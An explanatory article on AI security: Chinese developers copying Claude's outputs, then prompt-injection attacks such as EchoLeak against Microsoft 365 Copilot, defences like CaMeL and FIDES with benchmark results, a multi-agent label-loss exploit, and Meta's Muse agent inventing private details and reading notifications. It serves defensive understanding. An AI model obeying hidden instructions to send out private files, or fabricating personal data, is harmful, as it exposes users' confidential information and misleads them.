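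Even an accurate count wouldn't show how much a rival's model had improved. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot in July of using Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, to build Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and that some highlighted Moonshot's own technical innovations. The US agencies repeated the accusation in September. In its report that month, Anthropic wrote that Moonshot sent most of the requests in the operation described above to a different family of models, Opus, so the report doesn't settle whether Moonshot used Fable 5 to build Kimi K3.

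### People's data and a company's product

Unlike scraping WhatsApp, which harms the people whose details are taken, copying Claude's answers mainly harms Anthropic, which sells them. Anthropic argues that copying is also a wider security risk, because a rival can acquire a model's abilities without the safeguards that stop it from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. Those safeguards seem to have made copying harder in one case. Anthropic says Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and switched to models with weaker protection.

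When WhatsApp suspects someone of collecting data in bulk, it can refuse to show them a picture, but it can't make a real phone number less useful to a scammer. An AI company can alter its answers, and NSA, CISA and FBI recommend doing this subtly for suspected copiers to make the data less useful for training. They also say that the Chinese companies check for such countermeasures.

Altering replies could harm honest customers. Suppose an AI company has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to copiers, and its detector catches 90% of copiers but wrongly flags 0.1% of honest customers. It would flag 900 copiers and about 1,000 honest customers. Those honest customers would then get worse answers without knowing why. An identity check is safer because honest customers can pass it and keep using the service.

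Copying a model can expose people's data as well. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own users' requests to Claude, showed the users Claude's answers and saved exchanges for training. Xiaomi answered its users with its own models but later ran their conversations through Claude. The forwarded material included names, email addresses, companies' internal code and working passwords. In one case, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company thought Moonshot's Kimi model was answering, but the requests went to Claude and exposed live credentials for several Chinese companies to Anthropic.

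## Stopping an AI assistant from leaking private data

An AI assistant might leak a user's private data after reading a single email, whereas bulk collection takes many requests, and their number can expose the collector. Office assistants read their users' files alongside messages from strangers, and the language model receives it all as one continuous text. The model has no reliable way to tell the user's request from an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a message. If it follows the hidden instruction, the assistant may open a private file and send the contents to the stranger.

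This is prompt injection, one of the most common techniques in the AI security flaws that people report to Microsoft, according to Microsoft (2025).

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls the three conditions that make such leaks possible the "lethal trifecta". The assistant has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker may have written, and it can send data out. Removing any one of these would prevent the leak but make the assistant less useful. To answer an email about a contract, for example, an assistant has to read the email, open the contract and send a reply.

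### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw they called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. By emailing an employee, an outsider could make Copilot send out confidential company data that it had access to, even if the employee didn't click on anything. The researchers described it as the first "zero-click" flaw found in an AI system, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

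Microsoft already had a classifier meant to detect and block hidden instructions. The research paper *EchoLeak* (2025) explains that neither the classifier nor the safeguards behind it stopped the EchoLeak attack.

Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, and it became public on 11 June, rated "critical". Microsoft made the fix on its own systems, so customers had nothing to install, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had used the flaw in a real attack. Outsiders can't confirm this, because only Microsoft can search its records for signs of an attack.

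The following month Microsoft described its general approach to such flaws, without mentioning EchoLeak. Microsoft assumes that some injections will get past its detectors and tries to limit the harm they can do. For example, it blocks known ways for Copilot's answers to carry data to an outside server, and it lets customers keep sensitive files away from Copilot. Copilot also needs the user's approval for some actions, such as sending an email it has drafted.

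### Classifiers and provenance labels

A classifier predicts from a text's content whether it is an attack. Microsoft offers one called Prompt Shields, which it trained on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating. Microsoft calls this a probabilistic defence, meaning that it makes attacks less likely to succeed but can't stop all of them.

An attacker who keeps trying can get past even a very good classifier. If the classifier catches 99% of attacks and the attacker sends 100 different versions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming the classifier's mistakes are independent.

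A *provenance label* marks a text as coming from an untrusted source and limits what the text may influence. An email from a stranger gets the same label whether it contains a birthday greeting or an attack. Software outside the language model tracks the labels and enforces the rules, so they apply even if the email persuades the model. This method is called information flow control, and Meta's Policy Zones applies it to databases and web servers.

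The two best-known designs of this kind for assistants, both from 2025, are Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) and Microsoft's FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System). Microsoft's researchers present FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025).

### Forwarding a private file

Suppose Dana, who runs a small company, tells her AI assistant: "Send the salary file to our accountant, at the address in her latest email." That email is from an impostor. It contains a false address and hidden instructions for the assistant to attach the company's contracts. The salary file is labeled so that only Dana and the accountant, at her usual address, may read it.

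CaMeL uses two language models. The *planning model* decides what to do but never reads untrusted text. The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text but can't use any tools, such as those for opening files or sending email. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension of CaMeL, describes how they work together. For Dana's request, the steps would be:

1. The planning model reads Dana's request and writes a short program: find the email, extract an address from it, open the salary file, and send the file to that address.
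2. A program called an interpreter carries out these instructions and fetches the email.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a label showing that it came from an outside email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. The false address is not on the salary file's list of permitted readers, so it blocks the email.

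The request for the contracts fails earlier. It might fool the quarantined model, but that model has no tool for opening the contracts, and the planning model's program has no step that opens them.

Without the label, the address could look like part of Dana's request after passing through a language model. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) demonstrates the labeling with a similar email, and the extracted address is still marked as untrusted at the end.

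FIDES doesn't write the whole plan in advance. Its main model chooses one action at a time and can take earlier results into account, which would normally mean reading the email. To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted text under a name such as "email_1" and shows the main model only the name. The main model can ask a quarantined model to extract the address, which FIDES also stores under a name. When the main model asks to send the salary file there, FIDES checks two rules:

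- Untrusted text must not have influenced the decision to send something.
- Everyone who will receive the data must have permission to read it.

Dana's request passes the first rule because the main model never read "email_1", but the false address fails the second. If the main model had read "email_1", FIDES would have treated all the model's later decisions as untrusted and blocked the outgoing email under the first rule.

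As in Policy Zones, anything made from several sources keeps all of their restrictions. For example, if Dana and the accountant may read the salary file, and Dana and her lawyer may read the contracts, then only Dana may read a summary of both.

Sometimes the main model's next action depends on what an untrusted text says. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering "yes" or "no" to a question about the text, such as whether an email proposes a meeting. An attacker might still cause a wrong answer, but one word is too short to carry new instructions.

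| Part of the attack | Classifier | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden request for the contracts | Stops it only if it recognises the text as an attack | The plan has no step for opening contracts | The main model doesn't see the request, or can't send anything after reading it |
| False address | Probably misses it, because emails often contain addresses | Blocks it as an unauthorised reader | Blocks it as an unauthorised reader |

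These rules can also block legitimate requests. If the real accountant had changed her address, neither system would send her the file until someone updated the list. The assistant could ask Dana to approve the new address, but Costa and colleagues warn that people who see too many such questions stop reading them carefully.

### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a widely used set of 97 simulated tasks with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. The table shows the share of tasks that agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed when not under attack, and the number of attacks that succeeded in a separate test. The middle column is for an agent that follows similar rules but reads untrusted text directly.

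| Setting | No defence | Rules only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84% | 42% | 50% |
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |

FIDES stopped every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks than it did without a defence. Many of the failures were unavoidable under the rules. In several banking tasks, for example, the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a file, which FIDES is designed to prevent. Other failures happened because GPT-4o mishandled the names that stood for hidden text. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the agent that had only the rules grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

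The figure of zero successful attacks depends partly on the researchers' judgement. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and decided that none had really succeeded.

The labels in this test were also better than a company could expect, because a company has to label its data without knowing which types attackers will use. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so no attack could arrive in data labeled "trusted".

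### What the guarantees assume

Both designs depend on the user's own request being safe. If Dana pasted the impostor's email into her request, the planning model would treat the hidden text as her instructions.

They also don't prevent some kinds of harm. An attacker can still corrupt the content of an answer, for example by making the quarantined model return an empty summary. FIDES blocks direct copying of private data, but someone who can see which actions an agent takes, or how long they last, may be able to infer a little about the data it read. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists the same gaps in CaMeL, which it calls an academic prototype.

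The defences also make assistants slower and more expensive to run. For the median task on AgentDojo, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). FIDES can cost much more than CaMeL. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the language models cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES on 17 tasks that involve operating a computer.

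### Harder tests in 2026

AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, so a classifier can do well by learning to recognise their wording. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each attack repeatedly, based only on whether earlier versions had succeeded. A classifier called PIGuard had blocked all the fixed attacks on one agent, but 28% of the rewritten ones succeeded. Of the five defences that had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on this agent, only Progent remained effective. It limits the tools that the agent may use rather than trying to recognise attacks. Attacks worked best when the user's request was vague, such as a request to do whatever a message says.

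AgentDojo's tasks are also unusually predictable. In all but six, the agent can plan every step before it starts. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan along the way and follow some instructions from outside, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. The table shows the paper's results for GPT-4o.

| Defence | Type | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
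|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% | 38% |
| PromptGuard2 | Classifier | 60% | 27% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 10% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | Classifier | 0% | 0.9% |
| DRIFT | Plan that can change | 30% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Fixed plan and labels | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks with GPT-4o or any of the three other models in the main comparison. Its security result means little here, because an agent that does nothing would also stop every attack. The classifiers did no better overall. PromptGuard2 missed most of the attacks, while PIGuard and ProtectAI misclassified helpful instructions as malicious and blocked nearly all the work. Li and colleagues deliberately made every task unsuitable for a fixed plan, so their results show the worst case for CaMeL. Li also helped design PIGuard and DRIFT.

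CaMeL did better in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the original CaMeL paper. The 2026 study tested teams in which one agent divides the work among several others. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the teams' completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the defence may reduce task completion less as models improve.

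In a version of AgentDojo for teams, CaMeL cut the average share of attacks that succeeded from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of this improvement came from two older models. The rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, but GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5 might still fail against attacks designed for it.

The attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. In a demonstration, a user asked a team of agents to summarise a database of job applicants and send the summary to a colleague. One agent passed the summary to another as part of its instructions, and the label was lost. The second agent then treated an attacker's text from the database as a command and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by having agents pass instructions and data separately, with the labels attached, and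 no attack succeeded after that. They tested CaMeL's separation of plans from data but not its policies on who may read what. Those policies could have blocked more attacks but also more legitimate work.

### What is in released products

Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers who build their own agents. Microsoft marks FIDES as experimental, and developers have to turn it on. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) doesn't mention Copilot.

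In the announcement's example, an agent reads public bug reports about a piece of software. An attacker files a report instructing the agent to open a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. FIDES lets the agent open the file, but marks everything the agent does afterwards as private. FIDES then blocks the comment, because the tool for posting comments accepts only public data. Developers can have a person review blocked actions and decide whether to allow them.

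The released version treats output from unlabeled tools as trusted and public, so it gives no protection when a developer forgets a label. Microsoft says it may reverse this default. Label creep is a problem here too, because once an agent reads something untrusted, all its later work counts as untrusted unless the developer removes that text.

There is no sign that any released product uses CaMeL itself, but Google says the design of a safeguard in its Chrome browser is "inspired partially" by it. When Gemini carries out tasks on web pages, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic checks its proposed actions. The critic is itself a language model, so its approval is a judgement that could be wrong, not the result of a fixed rule about labels.

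### Private data in the wrong place without an attacker

Meta launched an AI agent called Muse in September 2026, and people downloaded it more than 10 million times in about two months. In November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described internal posts by Meta employees who had received alarming messages from Muse. One employee was chatting with Muse about tides and fishing weather when it gave him the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared it was sending him someone else's information. Other employees received messages about orders they hadn't placed and a childcare request they hadn't made.

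A member of Meta's Superintelligence team replied that Muse appeared to be inventing these details. He blamed built-in prompts meant to keep users engaged between conversations. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) describes the stray messages as confirmed hallucinations. Meta called the cases isolated incidents, according to *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026). A spokesperson said that employees test different versions of Muse from the public's so that the company can find such problems and add safeguards.

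If Meta is right, Muse invented the bank balance and didn't reveal anyone's real one. The employee couldn't tell, because an invented balance looks the same as a real one from another person's account. A classifier for prompt injection would not help, since nobody had attacked Muse. Provenance labels could help, because only a real balance would have a label showing which account it came from.

Labels could also stop a real mix-up between accounts, because the recipient would not be on the data's list of permitted readers. FIDES would need a change to do this, because it checks its rules before the agent uses a tool but not before it replies to the user. Costa and colleagues assumed that these replies were harmless, but they note that developers can add a check there.

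In another case, Muse reminded an employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, a messaging app. She wrote that she had not given Muse access to other apps. Signal encrypts messages as they travel between phones, but the recipient's phone may show the text in a notification, which other apps can read if they have permission. Meta's spokesperson said Android users must opt in before any app can read their notifications. However, one of the employee's colleagues had found that Muse had this permission by default on Android.

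A rule about who may read a message would not have prevented the reminder, because she was allowed to read this one. She objected that Muse had read it too, and only a check on what the agent may collect could have stopped that.
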